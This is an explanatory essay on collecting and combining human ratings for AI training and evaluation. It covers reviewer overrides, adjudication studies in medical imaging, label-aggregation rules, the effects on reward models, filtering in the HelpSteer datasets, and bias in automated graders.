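A smaller audit can show whether overwriting helps, without estimating either rate. If there are only two possible answers, every change either corrects a label or introduces an error, so experts need to judge only the changed items. In the example of 1,000 labels, reviewers changed 122. Experts would side with the original rater on 72 of those, or 59%, which would show the developer that the reviewers introduced more errors than they fixed. The developer should still mix in some unchanged items so that the experts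 don't know which ones were in dispute.

The audit's accuracy depends on its experts' judgment. If they learned the task from the same reviewers, or fill in the same four-box form, they will count some labels as corrected when the review made them wrong. Experts also make mistakes of their own, so more than one should judge each item.

### Right by whose standard

The audit also needs a definition of "right", which depends on whose judgement the developer meant to record. When a reviewer changes A to B because of the totals, the change counts towards f if the physician's job was to apply the form, and towards c if it was to give her medical opinion. Two honest auditors using different definitions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same reviewer.

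In descriptive labelling, the only clear standard for a correct label is the rater's own opinion. If a rater finds a joke offensive, a reviewer who finds it harmless has no error to correct.

On descriptive projects, reviewers still check for mistakes and careless work, but they do not choose the labels. A rater may click A and then write that B is better, misread the question, or rate fifty items in two minutes. The reviewer can ask her which answer she meant, or exclude the whole batch under a rule that the developer wrote before seeing the answers.

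### Review inside annotation companies

Two field studies describe review from the workers' side. Both are several years old, and most of the work they describe is labelling images.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, report on several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and on 24 interviews, some with managers elsewhere and with engineers who use labelled data. In Buenos Aires, reviewers confirmed or corrected the annotators' labels. They took questions they couldn't answer to the team leader, who could refer them to quality assurance, who could ask the client. At both companies, people settled doubts more by asking a superior than by comparing views with one another. Staff defined quality as doing what the client expects.

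One reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded that she "had been wrong all along". That may be a fair conclusion about a client's own product categories, since the client decides what it wants. But on a question of fact, the client's disagreement would not be enough to show that she was wrong.

The habit persisted even when a client left the decisions to the staff. In a trial project, the team had to count the vehicles in video from a petrol station and invent its own categories, deciding, for example, whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate class. The quality analyst said that the team tried to guess what the client would value most. To save time, one annotator counted each category, which left nobody to check the counts. The analyst said that the client would not accept the cost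 of cross-checking.

In Sofia, a client told annotators by email to draw a box around each face in a set of photographs and record the person's sex, age group and ethnicity, choosing from seven ethnic groups. The annotator who managed the project found it easy and said that nobody had asked him about it. Miceli and colleagues argue that classifications like these are set by people above the workers, who accept them as natural. Reviewers work from the same list, so they can change a label from Korean to Japanese but can't record that a face doesn't show a person's ethnicity.

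The study probably found more hierarchy than a random sample of companies would have, because Miceli and colleagues chose firms with traditional management, where they expected decisions to be easier to trace. Several annotators in Sofia also spoke little English, and the researchers admit that some gave over-simplified answers, which may partly explain the remark "It's easy." Hierarchy also helped the workers, who often felt overwhelmed when a client gave no clear instructions. A more practical criticism is that the companies kept no record of who had made a decision about the labels or why, so a buyer of such data couldn't estimate c or f.

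Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 people who run or manage annotation projects and 12 practitioners who depend on the labels. The annotation firms typically had three layers of checking. A quality analyst checked every attribute in every file, a senior analyst checked a random sample, and a project manager or the client did the final check.

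One annotator's daily target had risen in steps from 30 images to 65, while the analysts had to check 250 a day. Over an eight-hour day, the annotator had about seven minutes per image and the analysts about two. Annotators typically became analysts after six months, so a reviewer might have only slightly more experience than the annotator they were correcting. Two minutes may be enough to notice a missing box around a pedestrian, but probably not to work out why a physician preferred the plainer of two answers.

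Annotators had to redo rejected work, and it didn't count towards the day's target. Firms also commonly raised the target once most people could meet it. A worker in that position has to use her own time for every dispute.

In one case, a client rejected images because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guideline didn't include. One annotator objected that the difference was sometimes impossible to see, and that it didn't matter behind a fence the car would never approach. His superiors attributed the objection to laziness. He may have been wrong about what the car needed, but the client had made a new rule and treated work done before it as a mistake.

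Review also caught errors that nothing else did. One annotation tool tended to shift boxes out of place just before it crashed, which an analyst who knew about the crashes could detect but an automated check could not. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was usually around 98% when the data left the firm. Since reviewers and clients decide what counts as accurate, that figure mainly measures how well the labels fit their standard.

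There is less evidence about reviewers of chatbot answers. In September 2025, the Guardian reported one GlobalLogic rater's account of consensus meetings, in which two raters who disagreed had to settle on an answer. The rater said that the more domineering of the two got the other's answers changed. The account doesn't show how often this happened, but it is plausible in a job where people feel insecure. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic workers had published a letter that April demanding job security and fairer pay. Google says such ratings help measure its systems but don't directly affect its algorithms. Even so, the measurement will be worse if the more domineering rater decides the answer.

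### Specialists with the last word

The case for letting someone overrule a first opinion is strongest in medical imaging, where a specialist can often point to what a colleague missed.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina from people with diabetes. Three retina specialists separately graded every image for diabetic retinopathy, a complication that can cause vision loss, on five levels from none to proliferative. They then reviewed each image on which they differed, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed.

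The specialists working alone each caught between 74% and 82% of the cases graded moderate or worse in that final consensus. A majority vote of their separate grades would have caught 88%. The remaining 12%, or 25 cases, emerged only through discussion.

Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 gradable images, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. This imbalance could mean that graders had missed signs of disease at first, or that those who saw disease tended to persuade the others. No other test confirmed the final grades, and the specialists whose first grades fell short of this standard had helped to set it.

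The reasons for the disagreements suggest that graders had missed things. Three other eye doctors graded the same images, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. The most common cause, in 36% of cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, the dispute was over an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens that looked like disease. Dust leaves the same mark on many photographs, so a specialist who suspects it can look for it in others. These explanations came from one specialist who already knew the consensus, so they are weaker evidence than a blind audit would be.

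Discussion also improved the guideline. The specialists initially drew the boundaries between grades differently, and they settled many disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. A team that writes those definitions down can apply them to every later image, including those that no panel discusses.

### Vote, third rater, discussion or panel

The earlier example of physicians who each overlook the missing referral one time in five shows how the methods differ. The figures assume that the physicians make this mistake independently, and that in a discussion anyone who noticed the referral was missing always persuades the others.

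| Method, for 100 items | Right answers | Extra work after the first ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters, majority vote | 89.6 | None |
| Two raters, and a third on splits | 89.6 | 32 more ratings |
| Two raters, and a specialist who is right 95% of the time on splits | 94.4 | 32 more ratings |
| Two raters who discuss splits | 96 | 32 discussions |
| Panel of three who discuss splits | 99.2 | 48 discussions |

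If the third rater works blind, adding one only when the first two disagree gives the same answers as a majority vote of three and uses 232 ratings per 100 items instead of 300. But all the two-rater designs miss the 4 items on which both raters made the same mistake, because nobody looks at those again.

The figures for discussion are upper limits. If the majority on a panel always wins, the figure falls from 99.2 back to 89.6, and the 48 discussions bring no improvement.

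Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested such methods on 1,100 chest X-rays. Two separate panels of three radiologists looked for six findings in each image. The radiologists first worked alone, and each panel then discussed its disagreements through a website, in up to two rounds, without knowing who had written which comment. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two panels agreed with each other.

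| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Present if any reader saw it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy areas of lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
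| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Fractures are hard to find but easy to recognise. Once one radiologist pointed out a fracture, the others generally agreed, so accepting any fracture that a reader reported worked as well as discussion and took much less effort. Discussion helped most with oedema, where judgements depend on each reader's threshold between normal and abnormal. It did not help with cloudy areas of lung, and it slightly reduced agreement on nodules, partly because one panel was more inclined to hedge.

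The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but agreement within one panel is a poor predictor of whether another would reach the same conclusion. In one case, the two panels discussed the same possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions, so a developer who had hired only one panel would have recorded its conclusion as a consensus.

In another case, one reader measured the width of the heart against the width of the chest, which persuaded the two colleagues who had called the heart normal. Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' identities so that a dominant reader couldn't sway the others without this kind of evidence. They didn't test a version with names, so we can't tell how much the anonymity helped. They also measured whether panels gave the same answer, but had no CT scans to check whether that answer was correct.

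Once one physician notices that answer B lacks a referral, her colleagues can confirm it by looking, as they could with a fracture. The developer should therefore let a single well-founded objection reopen the item. Accepting every objection automatically would be riskier. If three raters each wrongly flag 5% of sound answers, independently of one another, about 14% of sound answers will receive at least one wrong flag. Coldness of tone is a matter of degree, like oedema, so the team needs an agreed threshold for when an answer is too cold.

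Medical researchers use all of these methods. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) covers 167 datasets for testing software that reads images of the eye. Of these, 17% had one grader, 26% had two and 25% had three or more, while the rest had no stated number. Teams settled disagreements by voting, talking, passing images round until everyone agreed, or calling in a senior clinician.

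A vote also gives every rater the same weight. *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage* (2026) describes a system whose labels came from a medical student, a surgical resident and a faculty surgeon. A two-to-one vote settled 52.7% of the 1,018 images. The student and the resident could outvote the surgeon on any image.

### Effects on the trained model

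Krause and colleagues kept the existing grades for their more than 1.6 million training images without adjudicating them. The specialists adjudicated grades only for the 1,958 test images and for 3,737 others that the researchers used to choose settings such as image resolution. Those 3,737 equal about 0.22% of the number of training images. The table gives the model's AUC for moderate or worse disease, which is the chance that the model ranks a random image with disease that severe above a random image without it.

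| Test labels | Earlier model | Earlier model with sharper images | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the specialists | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 reflects more than adjudication. The new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different architecture, and the researchers did not build a version with those changes but unadjudicated labels.

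A narrower result, on image sharpness, is more convincing. For mild or worse disease, sharper images appeared to improve the model by only about 1% when the researchers tested it against majority votes. Against the consensus labels, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. The majority votes had missed some microaneurysms, which are tiny, so the model got little credit for finding them. A team with only the majority labels might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computation.

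Later studies of trained models give mixed results:

- *GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* (2025) found that a model trained on labels that specialist trainees agreed on scored 87.05 on macro F1. The best model trained on one person's labels scored 84.82, although it had more images to learn from.
- *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* (2026) found that a model for reading MRI scans did worse with individual readers' scores than with consensus labels.
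- *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disputes between pathologists. With a third pathologist's vote the model's F1 was 0.791, and with a consensus of the original pathologists it was 0.790.

These results suggest that getting a second opinion matters more than how a team settles disagreements, at least when the experts mostly agree. The evidence is thin. In the MRI and canine studies, the test labels changed along with the training labels, so cleaner test labels could account for some of any gain. The stomach model was trained on images that people already agreed on, so its results reflect the selection of images rather than the settling of disagreements.

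If adjudicating a whole dataset is too expensive, the test set should take priority. In *Automated inversion time selection* (2024), a study of heart scans, a radiologist and a trainee separately read about a third of the cases from three centres, then resolved their disagreements. Because they had agreed closely, the trainee labelled the rest alone. The researchers used the labels the trainee made alone only for training and kept the jointly settled ones for the test.

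Specialists can all agree and still be wrong, and no method of settling disputes removes that risk. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) examined 44 studies of AI for detecting infection around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was somebody's reading of the same image given to the model, or its origin could not be established. If the X-ray doesn't show the infection, the whole panel can miss it. Physicians who judge the fever answers can at least consult medical guidance outside the two texts.

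### A procedure for changing labels

A developer can let reviewers correct mistakes without giving them the final say. The software first locks the physician's choice of A and her reason. A reviewer who prefers B then enters that as a second label and must name the fault in the first one. "Doesn't match the totals" would be an acceptable reason on a project that applies the form, but a project that collects medical judgement would require a medical fault.

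The physician then sees the reason and can accept the change or appeal. Somebody other than the reviewer should hear the appeal, without knowing who gave which label. The physician should be paid for time spent on the appeal, and losing an honest one shouldn't lower her score. Otherwise only the most confident raters will appeal, much as the louder person can win a consensus meeting. If the dispute shows that the guideline lacked a rule, like the one about dry grass, the developer should add it and clear the rater of any error.

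Appeals reach only the cases that someone contests, so the developer also needs blind re-review of a random sample. Screening programmes for eye disease offer models. In *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* (2022), senior graders received every image on which two graders had disagreed, plus a random 40% of all images. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images in diabetic retinopathy* (2023) covers a Chinese study in which a senior supervisor settled disagreements and the team had a random 20% of the gradings read again.

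The sample has to include items that nobody disputed. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), the researchers accepted a grade as correct when the algorithm and the regional grader agreed on it and no specialist had adjudicated the image. Any mistake the two shared therefore counted as correct for both. Data companies that send only flagged items to human experts can likewise miss mistakes that a rater and a checking model share.

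The audit should also determine how the company scores its reviewers. If it rewards them for the number of errors they find, they have a reason to mark correct labels as wrong. Scoring them on the number of labels they correct minus the number they make wrong discourages them from changing correct labels.

Finally, the developer keeps every label. It can use the original ratings to estimate c and f, and to undo a reviewer's changes if they were wrong. The original ratings may also be useful in training. *Different fundus imaging modalities and technical factors in AI screening* (2020) cites a study in which modelling each grader separately and then combining the predictions worked better than modelling an average grader. Modelling each grader separately would be impossible if reviewers had overwritten the grades.

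For the fever question, the finished record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rater's choice | A |
| Rater's reason | B never tells the parent to go to urgent care |
| Reviewer's choice | B |
| Reviewer's reason | B has the higher total |
| Result of blind appeal | A |
| Cause of the dispute | The form has no box for a missing referral |
| Effect on the rater's score | None |

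## Turning ratings into training targets and test scores

The finished record for the fever question contains three choices: the physician's A, the reviewer's B and the A from the appeal. Most training software expects one target for each pair of answers, so the developer needs a rule for turning several choices into one target. A careless rule can discard information that separate rating and good record-keeping preserved.

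### Rules for combining ratings

Suppose five physicians have rated a pair separately, and three of them chose A. The developer has six main options.

| Rule | Resulting target | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one rating | A or B, depending on whose rating it is | Easy prescriptive items, or descriptive labels spread over many similar items |
| Majority vote | A | Prescriptive labels and questions of fact |
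| Vote weighted by estimated accuracy | Usually A, but B if its supporters are more reliable | Prescriptive labels from raters of uneven skill |
| Drop disputed items | None | Prescriptive labels, while somebody repairs the guideline |
| Soft label | 60% A, 40% B | Descriptive labels |
| Every rater's answer | Five choices, each with a rater's ID | Descriptive labels, and the archive of any project |

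A majority vote improves prescriptive labels by removing occasional slips. In descriptive labelling, it deletes the views of the two physicians who chose B.

Soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer, have the opposite weakness. If each physician overlooks the missing referral one time in five, the soft label will be about 80% A. A model trained on that label will treat the omission as a matter of reasonable disagreement, when a fifth of the physicians made a mistake.

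No rule can recover information that the votes don't contain, such as a lone dissenter's reason for choosing A.

The usual way to weight raters by accuracy comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It needs no gold labels:

1. On each item, take the share of votes for each answer as a first guess at the probability that it is right.
2. Using those guesses, estimate how often each rater chooses A when A is right and B when B is right. Also estimate how often each answer is right overall.
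3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item, giving more weight to the raters who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the method estimates that one rater is 90% accurate and two others are each 60% accurate, and suppose A and B are right equally often. If the first rater chooses A and the other two choose B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4, so A has an 80% chance of being right although it lost the vote.

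The method assumes that every item has one right answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. When professional schools differ, it treats the smaller school as inaccurate. If its estimated rates were 85% and 65%, as in the earlier screening example, one rater from the majority would outweigh two from the minority. If a template leads all the raters to make the same error, the method will rate them all as excellent.

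### What a majority label does to a reward model

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. The model gives each answer a reward, and the probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the reward for A minus the reward for B. This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. At d = 0, the model predicts an even split. Turning the formula round gives the difference that a given split implies:

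d = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

If ten raters split 6 to 4 in favour of A, d is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. If they split 9 to 1, it is ln 9, or about 2.20. A majority vote labels both pairs "A preferred".

Training reduces a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. With a majority label, the penalty keeps shrinking as d grows, so training keeps pushing d up for both pairs until it ends or until regularisation, which limits extreme values, stops the increase. With a soft label, the push on d is the observed share minus the predicted probability. For the 6-to-4 pair, the push falls to zero at d = 0.41 and becomes negative above that, which brings d back down.

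A real reward model learns from thousands of pairs and rarely fits any one of them exactly. Suppose a dataset has a large number of pairs so alike that the model gives them all the same difference. The formula then shows what it would learn from each kind of label:

| Label on each pair | d if 60% prefer A | d if 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| One rating | 0.41 | 2.20 |
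| Majority of three | 0.61 | 3.55 |
| Majority of five | 0.77 | 4.75 |

When raters split 60/40 between responses A and B, collecting one rating per pair preserves the split on average, because 40% of such pairs are labelled B. A developer who pays for five ratings per pair and keeps only the majority label gets a more exaggerated reward than one who pays for a single rating. The exaggeration is useful if A is correct and the B ratings are mistakes, but not if the 40% simply prefer shorter answers.

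Soft labels don't make a chatbot reproduce the split either. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn reward while penalising it for drifting from its starting point. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, the ideally trained chatbot gives A with odds of e^(d/β) to 1, where d is A's reward minus B's and β is the weight of the penalty. With d = 0.41, it gives A 60% of the time if β = 1 and about 98% of the time if β = 0.1. A developer who wants the chatbot to keep giving both kinds of answer has to arrange that separately, for example by having it ask how much detail the user wants.

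### Whether reward models notice disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters each). Raters preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

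The researchers read samples of these disputes and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disputes come from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. For example, an answer that is much longer than the other may also contain a fault that only some raters noticed.

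They then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from a small Llama 3 model, and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers. One model, trained to predict averaged HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

The next table shows how often each model chose the answer a rater preferred and how well it told strongly disputed pairs from agreed ones. The second measure is an AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

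| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rating | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Predicts an average and a spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicts the share of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Training on every rating made the Bradley–Terry models' predictions less confident. On MultiPref pairs with an agreed winner, the average predicted probability for the chosen answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the models were no better at finding disputes, partly because a small difference in reward can mean either that everyone finds the answers about equal or that half the raters strongly prefer each one. A single number per answer can't distinguish these cases, but the models in the last two rows can because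 they also estimate how widely opinions of an answer vary.

Dispute detection improved, but accuracy hardly changed. Even at the best AUC, the model would rank a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen agreed one only about 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models to remove disputed pairs or treat them specially, and leave training a chatbot on these rewards to future work.

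### What filtering removes

NVIDIA handles disagreement in its preference datasets by filtering it out. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used a six-step scale and averaged the three closest ratings for each pair of answers, as HelpSteer3 later did. They numbered the steps from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie, and rounded the average. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

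These rules remove more disagreement than they seem to, because on every remaining pair the ratings that were kept all favour the same answer. Three ratings within two points of one another can favour different answers only if each is −1 or 1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the rules drop the pair.

Suppose two physicians rate the fever answers −2 ("A is better"), one rates them 1 and two rate them 2. The three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The pair enters the training set as "B is better", although two of the five physicians preferred A just as strongly.

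Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, which they credit to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. But a figure calculated after filtering doesn't measure how much all the raters originally agreed. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match, and keeping only three matching answers would produce perfect agreement.

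Filtering was still a defensible choice here, because raters worked from one written list of priorities. The resulting reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of how often a model picks the designated better answer, and led more than 140 others in October 2024. The steps towards that score show where some of the improvement came from:

| Training on the same filtered preferences | RewardBench |
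|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Stronger preferences count for more | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from a model trained on helpfulness scores | 93.7 |
| The same, with the change from the starting model extended further | 94.1 |

In the second row, the team multiplied each pair's penalty by 1, 2 or 3, according to how much better the preferred answer was. These gains came from using the strength of cleaned-up preferences and adding separate scores for the same answers, not from preserving disagreement.

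Written reasons didn't help in this test. A model trained to write out a full comparison before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. The researchers warn that they had only about 6,600 items with free-form reasons, and that more structured reasons might work better.

Using the strength of a preference also makes raters' habits matter more. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters mostly gave firm judgements, while Translated's mostly judged the responses to be nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If habit is the cause, a "better" from one company's raters counts twice as much in training as a "slightly better" from the other's, even when both groups saw the same difference in quality.

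### Whether a dispute belongs to the item

Dropping disputed items makes the most sense if the items themselves are unclear. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in a workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 people from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's early preference data. Two people judged each pair twice, at different times, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two answers.

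Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. When the researchers dropped the 10 to 13% of items with the largest disagreements, kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.72. But these items were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. A developer who dropped "ambiguous" pairs would therefore remove largely different pairs depending on which format the raters had used.

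Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format and the raters than on the item. Their design can't fully separate the effect of format from ordinary inconsistency, because nobody repeated the same format. With only two raters per item, a single careless answer could put an item in one set and not the other. Either way, a large disagreement between two people is weak grounds for deleting an item, and it would be safer to get more ratings first.

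### When several answers are acceptable

Asking raters which answer is best can also hide their agreement that more than one is good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A rule that keeps only one answer discards the other date.

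Twenty Malaysian participants judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Similarly, 21.5% of prompts had two or more answers that were accepted unanimously, compared with about 18% expected by chance. Participants were often willing to accept more than one answer, but these numbers are little evidence that groups of them shared a particular view of a question. The participants' written reasons are better evidence.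 For instance, some accepted an answer about the use of Malay at work because it explained the tension between national identity and office practice.

Chua and colleagues also studied a stricter rule than most reward models use. They compared the full set of acceptable answers with a single winner, and did not train a reward model. A Bradley–Terry model scores every answer and can give two good ones nearly the same reward, unless majority labels have already separated their scores. Chua and colleagues' form is still worth copying for descriptive projects. A developer can ask whether each answer is acceptable before asking which is better, and can then tell a choice between two good answers from a choice between two bad ones.

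### More items or more raters

A developer who can pay for 1,000 test ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 items, or have 20 people rate each of 50 items.

For an average score, more items usually work better. If all the ratings come from different people, the uncertainty in the average is roughly:

(variance between items) / N + (variance between ratings of the same item) / (N × K)

N is the number of items and K is the number of raters per item. With a fixed budget, N × K doesn't change, so the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when K is 1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in practice. Studies that rated each document once gave more stable rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

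Five raters are too few to measure the spread of opinion on an item reliably. If 60% of people would prefer option A, there is a 34% chance that at least four of the five raters choose it, which makes a contested item look settled. The chance of seeing at least 80% support falls to 17% with ten raters and 5% with twenty.

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off by simulation. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of dividing a budget, using existing datasets with several ratings per item and statistical models fitted to them. The team simulated two AI models, one worse than the other, and checked how reliably the two could be told apart under each division of the budget (Korn and Welty, *Building better AI benchmarks*, 2026).

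On every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and reaching that minimum almost always took more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty advise spending the budget on more raters per item when the test should capture the range of opinion, and on more items when it should measure accuracy against the majority vote. The usual three to five raters per item can be too few to capture the range of opinion, while still leaving too few items to measure accuracy well.

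*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports a larger rating budget and less simple advice. Most simulations treat each rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters judge many items, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita and colleagues therefore tracked raters across items. They used DICES, in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and a set of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. To create the worse model, they changed 30% of its responses at random.

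The table shows the smallest tested budget that was enough to distinguish the models. The number in brackets is how many raters per item worked best at that budget.

| Data | Tracks raters across items | Accuracy against the majority | Match with the spread of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | No | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES | Yes | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxic comments | No | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
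| Toxic comments | Yes | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

For the toxic comments, tracking raters multiplied the budget needed for majority accuracy by five. One rater per comment was still best, as Korn and Welty's advice suggests, but the DICES conversations needed 40 raters each even for majority accuracy. A developer should therefore run a pilot on its own kind of data before choosing how many raters to use per item.

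All these figures come from simulations. The researchers drew the same people's ratings repeatedly to imitate larger panels, so 100 raters per item doesn't always mean 100 different people. Real models also differ systematically rather than randomly. For example, one model might miss emergencies, and a 50-item test might not include any.

### Automated graders inherit the template

After collecting reviewed ratings, a developer often tunes an automated grader to reproduce them. The developer then reports how often the grader agrees with ratings held back from tuning. High agreement shows that the grader imitates the process that produced the ratings, including its mistakes.

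Suppose the four-box form leads to the wrong label on 20 of 100 medical emergencies because it has no box for a missing referral. Reviewers check labels against the form's totals, so they keep those 20 and overwrite any that don't match. The developer tunes a grader on the reviewed labels, and it agrees with reviewed labels on 95 of 100 new emergencies of the same kind. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 75%, if it was wrong in all five disagreements, to 85%, if it was right in all five. Hiring more raters to confirm the 95% wouldn't help if they used the same form.

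The error spreads further if the developer also uses the grader to reward a chatbot. The chatbot learns to write answers like B, and the same grader then gives it higher scores.

HelpSteer3 provides some evidence that reward models learn the preferences written into a rating guideline. Its raters had to consider whether code was well commented and followed an established style, as well as whether it was correct. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on these coding items and tested it on RM-Bench, which includes chat, maths, code and safety questions. The model chose the better answer in 94.0% of pairs where that answer was also longer or more heavily formatted, but in only 52.2% of pairs where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted. The researchers believe the guideline's style rules contributed to the 94.0% score.

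The same project shows that such preferences can vary between parts of one dataset. A model trained on the English items ranked a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual items, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both started from the same language model, so the difference probably came from the training data. The raters, prompts and answers all differed between the two sets of items, so any of them could be the cause.

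Benchmarks can also reflect a grader's habits. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared their reward model with a rival, Skywork, on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other where people had supplied the right answers, but Skywork led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had supplied them. This may be because Skywork's training data included judgements by GPT-4, in which case part of its lead came from resembling GPT-4.

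An automated judge can hide disagreement among raters even if nobody has tuned it on a project's ratings. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judging pairs from MultiPref picked a winner in 73.1% of pairs where raters agreed and 76.0% of pairs where they strongly disagreed. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge scored the complying answer higher every time. A developer that had deliberately chosen a cautious policy would lose points for it. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. That is sensible for a single capability score, but the developer should then check its model's answers to the removed prompts against its own policy.

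The developer could check a grader independently by comparing its verdicts with the choices of physicians who have never seen the form. The developer could also delete the one urgent instruction from each of several good answers and count how often the grader's score falls. The second test needs no new ratings, but it covers only the omissions that somebody thought to test.

### What a dataset should publish

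The original HelpSteer2 release included only combined ratings and left out items with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements between raters because the dataset's creators supported releasing the individual ratings.

A developer or data company that wants users to be able to judge its data should publish the following:

| What to publish | What a user can then check |
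|---|---|
| Every original rating, with a lasting ID for each rater | How raters split, and whether a few people account for the pattern |
| When each rating was made, and what the rater could already see | Whether the ratings were independent, including of model suggestions |
| Every change, with who made it and why | How often reviewers overrode raters |
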